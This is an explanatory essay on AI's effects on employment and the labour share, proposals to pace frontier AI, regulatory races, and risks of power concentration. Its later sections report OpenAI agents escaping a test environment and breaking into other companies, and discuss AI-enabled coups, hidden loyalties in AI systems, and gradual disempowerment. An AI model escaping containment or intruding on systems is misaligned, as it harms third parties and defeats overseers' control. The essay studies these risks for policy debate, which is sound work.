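AI's effect on total employment was hard to see in early 2026. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), Barr described a labour market that was stabilising after a slow summer. According to investingLive, he saw little evidence so far that AI was raising unemployment. HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports that he also warned of a "jobless boom", in which productivity grows while many people become almost unemployable. By early December, new weekly claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to their lowest level in decades.

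However, firms that lay off few workers may also hire few. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline, and pay changed little. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both studies predate the current AI models. If the American result is right, the first people to lose were those who did not yet have a job and so had no bargaining power.

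### The falling labour share

Wages and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The country is on track for its first year with labour's share below half since records began in 1929. That share can fall even when pay rises. If pay grows by 4 per cent while total income grows by 6, labour's share drops from 50 to about 49 per cent.

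A narrower measure of labour's share of income, which covers only nonfarm businesses, was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

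These figures put a rough upper limit on AI's contribution. The labour share has fallen by 11 percentage points since 2000. If it was 57 per cent, the top of its recent range, when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about 4 of those points were lost after that. Even if AI caused all of that later fall, it would account for less than two fifths of the total decline.

It almost certainly did not. Profits have been growing much faster than pay, and rose by 9 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but companies can earn more for many reasons. AI may so far have lowered labour's share of income mainly by enriching firms that sell chips and computing power, which employ relatively few people. That would fit with the low number of layoffs.

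Most of the decline therefore came before generative AI and took two decades. Earlier automation probably contributed. Acemoglu argues in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* that technology has created new tasks more slowly since the 1980s and that these tasks have favoured highly skilled workers. American workers' share fell even though they had plenty of time to protect it, contrary to what the popular claim about speed implies about gradual change.

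### Votes and unions

Workers who lose bargaining power in the market can try to regain it through politics. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* connects the low labour share with public discontent, which changes little unless people vote or organise.

Most workers who have won limits on new technology in recent years still had their jobs and already belonged to a union. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, and won a rule that studios cannot require them to use AI. American dockworkers stopped work for three days in 2024 and later secured limits on automation at ports. Both groups could halt an industry by striking, which people who have already left the labour force cannot do. Unions also cover fewer of the workers who remain, with membership falling from 20 per cent of American employees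 in 1983 to about 10 per cent in 2024.

There is better evidence that economic losses change votes. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that American areas more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards Republican presidential candidates and elected more ideologically extreme members of Congress. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 rose more where firms had installed more robots. In western Europe, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig linked exposure to robots with votes for the radical right. These studies compare places or people with more and less exposure, so they can't show whether a faster shock would have changed more votes than a slower one of the same size.

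A policy can also win votes in areas that lost factories without restoring workers' power there. Trump's tariffs of 2018–19 were partly a response to those losses. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found that the tariffs did not raise employment in the protected industries, while foreign retaliation reduced farm employment. People in the protected areas nevertheless became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020.

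## What the evidence implies for arguments about the pace of AI

Frontier pace is how fast the most capable AI systems improve, and diffusion pace is how fast AI spreads through firms, governments and the public. Most of the recent argument about AI concerns frontier pace at a few companies. Dockworkers who win limits on automated cranes, by contrast, slow the diffusion of a technology that already exists. A policy can slow one pace and leave the other unchanged, and different people gain in each of the four combinations of fast and slow.

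| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow frontier** | Established firms, professions and officials | Developers who were behind, and ordinary users |
| **Fast frontier** | The few people who control the newest systems | Owners of computing power, and firms that adopt first |

If frontier progress and diffusion are both slow, established firms and professions have time to copy, buy or regulate whatever threatens them. If only diffusion is fast, weaker developers can catch up and ordinary users soon have tools about as good as anyone's, although workers may still lose their jobs quickly. If only frontier progress is fast, a few people have far better systems than everyone else. If both are fast, many people get powerful tools but have to pay for computing power, and workers and regulators have the least time to respond. These are only tendencies. In the four American industries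 that Rothaermel and Hill studied, the assets newcomers needed besides the technology mattered more than speed.

The gap in AI capability between developers and the public depends on how fast the best systems improve and how soon the public gets them. Suppose the ability of the best system doubles every year and the public gets each system six months after its developer does. The developer's system is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the public's (2^0.5). If ability doubles every three months and the delay stays at six months, the ratio rises to four (2²). Cutting the delay to a month and a half would bring the ratio back to 1.4.

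Slowing the frontier therefore narrows the gap, but delaying public release while research continues widens it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recently pushed back both its release schedule for frontier models and the training of its next one.

### Time for institutions to catch up

The oldest argument for slowing frontier AI is that it would give governments time to react. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) in terms of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to something vastly greater. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, he thought institutions could respond to a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries. He defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Current proposals to slow AI aim to gain months or a few years.

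In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. It warned that automated AI research could make systems improve faster than people can understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and legal tools for pacing that research, but did not say when they should be used. One signatory added that a badly designed version of these tools could make things worse.

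The signatories also explained why companies do not slow down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company gets more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, nevertheless paused training after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies. Altman later said AI development might need pacing to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

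Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had two reasons for wanting to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the OpenAI incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. The essay, published in September, proposed three steps:

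1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment work, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them.

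In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a complete pause but outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block dangerous training as well as releases. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Because these limits apply to how capable AI becomes, a company could in principle reach one very quickly and still comply.

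### How much time the delays would buy

According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic chose on its own to delay the main training run of its next model until at least January 2027. It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on better models.

Forecasters expect the first step, a six-week training delay, to change very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to study the waiting periods.

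| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's second row is for a wait of 60 to 90 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates are not independent. Lifland's are medians of very wide ranges and are based on the assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027.

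If the figures are roughly right, the wait initially proposed would gain about a third of a year, when Amodei wanted one or two years. At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, gaining a full year would take a wait of nearly six months. It would probably take longer, because the delay gained per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. Amodei's plan could still gain a year in principle, because it would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially.

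Lifland also doubts that a year is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. Amodei thinks a pause would be infeasible and would risk letting authoritarian states build AI first.

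In earlier shocks, extra time helped mainly when somebody was going to use it. Allen argues that slower invention in industrial Britain would have kept wages rising because capital could have accumulated alongside it. But American workers had two decades to defend their share of national income and lost much of it anyway, and French and Dutch managers stalled until the public lost interest in reform. Amodei's case is therefore strongest for alignment, which companies already pay people to work on. It is weaker for legislation and public debate, which nobody has committed to finishing by any date. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello, and a few months would not be long enough for institutions that slow.

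### When regulators learn too late

Waiting can also make regulation harder, because companies keep growing while governments study them. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes this as a race. Regulating a well-understood industry is easy in principle, since a government can impose the right rules while the industry is still small. But nobody yet knows the right rules for a new technology. Regulators learn them mostly by watching people use it, and more use makes the industry bigger, which gives it more power to stop regulators from acting on what they have learned.

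Callander's argument has no formal model, but a simple example shows how speed matters to it. Suppose regulators understand a technology once people have used 100 units of it in total, and the industry can block any law once it sells 40 units a year.

| Year | Fast growth: sold this year | Fast growth: total so far | Slow growth: sold this year | Slow growth: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
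| 2 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | 20 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 155 | 25 | 75 |
| 6 | 160 | 315 | 30 | 105 |

With fast growth, the industry can block laws in year 4, but regulators don't know which law to pass until year 5. With slow growth, regulators know in year 6, two years before the industry is strong enough to stop them. Slower diffusion helps regulators here because their knowledge depends on accumulated experience, while the industry's political power depends on its current size. If that power depended on accumulated profits instead, and the industry could block laws after selling 75 units in total, then at either speed it could block them before regulators knew which law to pass.

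An industry's size is only a rough guide to its power. Callander draws on the economist Mancur Olson's theory that politicians respond to groups that can deliver votes. An industry can deliver votes if it employs many people, has a message the public likes, has money to spend, or is located where the electoral system makes votes count most. Cryptocurrency firms had little besides money, yet Callander notes that they became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

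Two earlier studies reach different conclusions about how long to wait before adopting a new technology. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), analyse a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and find that it should usually adopt the technology gradually. Callander uses their work to support waiting when regulators can learn in a laboratory, before the industry grows. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), finds that when society learns through use, faster adoption can be better because harms appear sooner, particularly if society can later reverse course. Callander accepts Gans's view of learning but argues that society becomes less able to reverse course as the industry grows.

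The right advice depends on the harm. Evaluators can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people attack computer networks, so slowing the frontier gives them more time to learn, but they can't learn in a laboratory what AI will do to wages or elections. Companies may know more than regulators about the dangers, but Callander cites work with Hongyi Li showing that it is hard to persuade companies to reveal what they know when they hope to profit, and harder when competition is strong.

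The same race can lock in one version of the technology. The first companies to succeed in the market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers then have a reason to copy that approach, since an unfamiliar one would be easier to regulate out of existence. Early winners in post-communist countries acted similarly when they blocked further reform after profiting from the first steps.

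Callander suggests two remedies. Legislators could give an independent agency authority over AI early, before companies learn to seek out friendly regulators. By contrast, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only after the abuses that led to the 2008 crisis. The industry could still gain influence over an AI agency, so legislators would have to choose carefully whether lawyers, economists or engineers ran it. Alternatively, rules could separate the parts of the industry with the most money from those with many employees and public sympathy. In the best case, AI companies would then compete in politics as well as in the market, which would leave them too divided to overwhelm legislators and push them to reveal what they privately know about the technology when they lobby.

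So far AI companies have grown richer faster than they have gained goodwill. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that politicians in Washington were losing patience with the industry's leaders and had come to see them as a liability. These leaders are also asking for laws, which Callander's account does not obviously predict. Either the industry is unusually worried about its own product or it wants the particular laws it is asking for.

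### Whether slowing protects the leaders

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, takes the second view. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and small ones cannot. A $20 million audit takes 0.04 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

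The strength of this objection depends on how much computing a model must use before a law covers it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷, so the rule would cover models built with a hundredth as much computing. A cutoff of 10²⁷ would avoid most of the problem, although a fixed number covers more developers each year as computing gets cheaper. Sacks had reasons to oppose the plan besides small companies' costs. In September, he described fears about AI as "becoming a panic" and said safety was up to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

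Amodei had answered the same charge in August on the social network X. California's law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million. The kind of pacing Anthropic would prefer would restrain only the very best models, not companies that are catching up. Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best systems need so much computing. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) lets anyone run it, which helps somewhat but shifts power towards those who own the most chips.

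Suppose a challenger is twelve months behind the leader, and a waiting period delays the leader by four months. If the rule applies only to the leader, the gap shrinks to eight months. If it applies to both, the challenger is still twelve months behind and also has compliance costs. Amodei's statements on this point seem to conflict. The August post says pacing would hurt the leading laboratories' business and help challengers, but the September essay says a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice their commercial advantage. Both can be true if the leaders keep their positions relative to one another while smaller companies gain on all of them, but that would require lasting exemptions for the smaller companies.

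Karpf (2026) makes a different criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but that every proposal happens to benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race at the time and could change its commitments when they became inconvenient. Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the state requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

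The November proposals address part of this, since they would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block models, but they do little about the difference in pay. The plan, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for negligence. An incumbent seeking protection would more likely ask for one national rule and immunity from lawsuits.

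Comin and Hobijn's study of old industries gives some support to the suspicion of capture. But unlike China's boat owners, who obstructed other people's railways, Anthropic is proposing limits on its own most valuable product. The charge would be much stronger if a final law exempted nobody, or if companies stopped supporting it once they began to lose customers because of it.

### Seizing power with automated workforces

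Fast progress could let a small group take over a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who want to seize power have always needed many others' help. Soldiers can refuse orders and officials can leak plans. If a plot needs 20 people and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it, the plot has a 12 per cent chance of staying secret (0.9²⁰). If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs three people, that chance rises to 73 per cent.

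Davidson and co-authors identify three main dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then use. A few people could have exclusive access to abilities such as strategic planning or hacking. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how each might lead to a coup once armies use autonomous weapons. For example, military robots might obey a president's illegal orders, or one company might secretly control systems it had sold to the army.

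Speed is only part of this argument. AI soldiers that never refuse orders would be as dangerous after fifty years of development as after five. Faster progress adds to the risk because governments under competitive pressure may deploy such systems before testing them properly, and because a lead of a few months may mean a much larger difference in ability. Events could also move faster than elections, and only people with the best AI might understand what was happening in time to respond.

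Hadshar acknowledges good reasons for doubt. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and people who hold power now will defend it if they can see the threat. Feedback from AI research to AI progress may be weak, and would-be usurpers may not trust their own systems. Russia's oligarchs are another reason for doubt, since their wealth did not protect them once the state had recovered its strength. A very rich AI company might well meet the same end unless it also gained control of armed force or of the people who command it.

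Powell's model also suggests that an incumbent who foresees a sudden loss of power has a reason to strike first. A government or rival company that expected to fall permanently behind might therefore act before that happened. A shift gradual enough that nobody expected to lose everything would make this less likely. Hadshar raises a similar worry about publicity, because if everyone believes that others are trying to seize power, more of them may try it themselves.

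### Losing influence by degrees

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas et al., 2025) argues that slow progress has its own danger. On this account, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if nobody plans a coup and no AI system rebels. Each step can be sensible by itself, as when a firm replaces an expensive department with AI or a ministry automates its decisions. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their money to influence the state.

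If a government gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on workers, a general strike would threaten it with bankruptcy. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and workers only 10 per cent, the government could sit out the same strike. Citizens would still have the vote, but they would have lost much of the de facto power that backed it. This is worrying because, in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, European elites extended the vote because they feared revolt, and automated police could remove that fear permanently.

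The evidence on democratic erosion supports the claim that people find it hard to resist small steps, but it is an imperfect match for gradual disempowerment by AI. An elected leader who weakens the courts is a visible opponent whom voters can remove, as Polish voters removed their governing party in 2023. Gradual disempowerment might have no such opponent. On the other hand, companies that adopt AI for ordinary business reasons do not particularly want to disenfranchise anyone, so a government that noticed the problem early could probably tax or regulate them without a constitutional crisis.

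Slowing frontier AI development would postpone this process but would not make anyone notice it. One remedy is to set a baseline in advance, so that people compare each small loss with the starting point instead of the previous month. A legislature could decide now to review taxation or voting rules if, say, labour's share of income falls below 45 per cent, which would give the review a definite date even if the decline was gradual.

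### Concentration and speed

Some researchers think the debate gives speed too much attention. Richard Ngo, who formerly worked at OpenAI, has come to prefer asking whether a takeoff would be concentrated in one organisation or distributed across many. Hadshar has sorted the dangers by two other questions, whether people or AI systems end up with power and whether anyone set out to obtain it. Intention seems to Hadshar to matter more than whether the change is sudden or gradual. Combining intention with speed gives four kinds of case:

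| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody seeks power** | A coup with automated weapons | An elected leader weakens courts and the press over years |
| **Nobody plans the outcome** | Companies compete to release highly persuasive AI, and public debate collapses | Institutions slowly stop needing people |

Slowing AI development would make the most difference in the two sudden cases. In the gradual ones, the number of companies and governments with advanced AI, and what they can do to one another, probably matters more than the pace.

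The speed of AI progress and the concentration of power are connected, but the direction of the connection is not obvious. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once argued that even a takeoff lasting several years could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (the ability to take over the world). During the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of its rivals might have had such an advantage. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and companies have such leads today.

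In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument after finding a mistake. If a company knows 300 things that its rivals do not, and the field makes 100 discoveries a year, the company is three years ahead. If the field then makes 1,000 a year, the same 300 secrets give it a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000. A general acceleration therefore shortens leads, as long as most discoveries reach everyone. Keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would be almost as hard as turning one into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

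The exception is a company that produces much of the acceleration itself. If two otherwise identical projects keep all their discoveries secret, the one that starts three years ahead stays three years ahead. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30 per cent of the important research would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. A commenter pointed out that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

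Fast progress therefore concentrates power mainly when companies keep their advances to themselves. A company that used AI to automate its own research and kept the results private would come close to this case. Publishing discoveries, or giving auditors and several governments access to the best systems, would reduce the company's advantage whether progress was fast or slow, but it could also spread dangerous abilities. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a slow, steady takeoff would probably spread powerful models more widely, but still prefers it because sudden jumps could outpace safeguards.

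Concentration would also make pacing easier, because a single developer would have no rival to race against and could stop whenever it saw a problem. As Hadshar notes, this could reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but everyone else would then depend on that developer's good intentions. People who want slower frontier AI development and people who fear concentrated power can therefore disagree about whether to merge AI projects, even if they agree about every risk.

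### What governments have shown they can do

The American government has already overruled a leading AI company at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. An executive order in June had set out a voluntary system for showing models to the government before release and disclaimed any intention to require licences.

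The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to take over the work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, but a federal appeals court upheld this one in September.

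These episodes are evidence against the idea that AI companies have already outgrown the state, but weaker evidence about whether the state can regulate them. An official can remove one product within days using powers that Congress granted for other purposes, but a general rule on training needs evidence, agreement among legislators and people to enforce it. At the end of September, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

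A forced withdrawal also affects diffusion. Customers lose access to the model, but its developer may still be able to use it in research, so the gap between insiders and the public could grow. Slowing the frontier would require control over training and internal use, which are much harder for outsiders to observe than a product on sale. Embedded evaluators are therefore important to Amodei's plan, because without them nobody outside a company could tell whether it was obeying a waiting period.

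Giving the state that control would restrain companies but also shift power to the government. Hadshar warns that more government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involved this kind of issue, because the company refused two uses of AI that could strengthen a government against its own citizens. Amodei's proposal would require the government to follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so weak. Much would then depend on which courts and legislators could review the decisions, and whether they could do so before the next model arrived.
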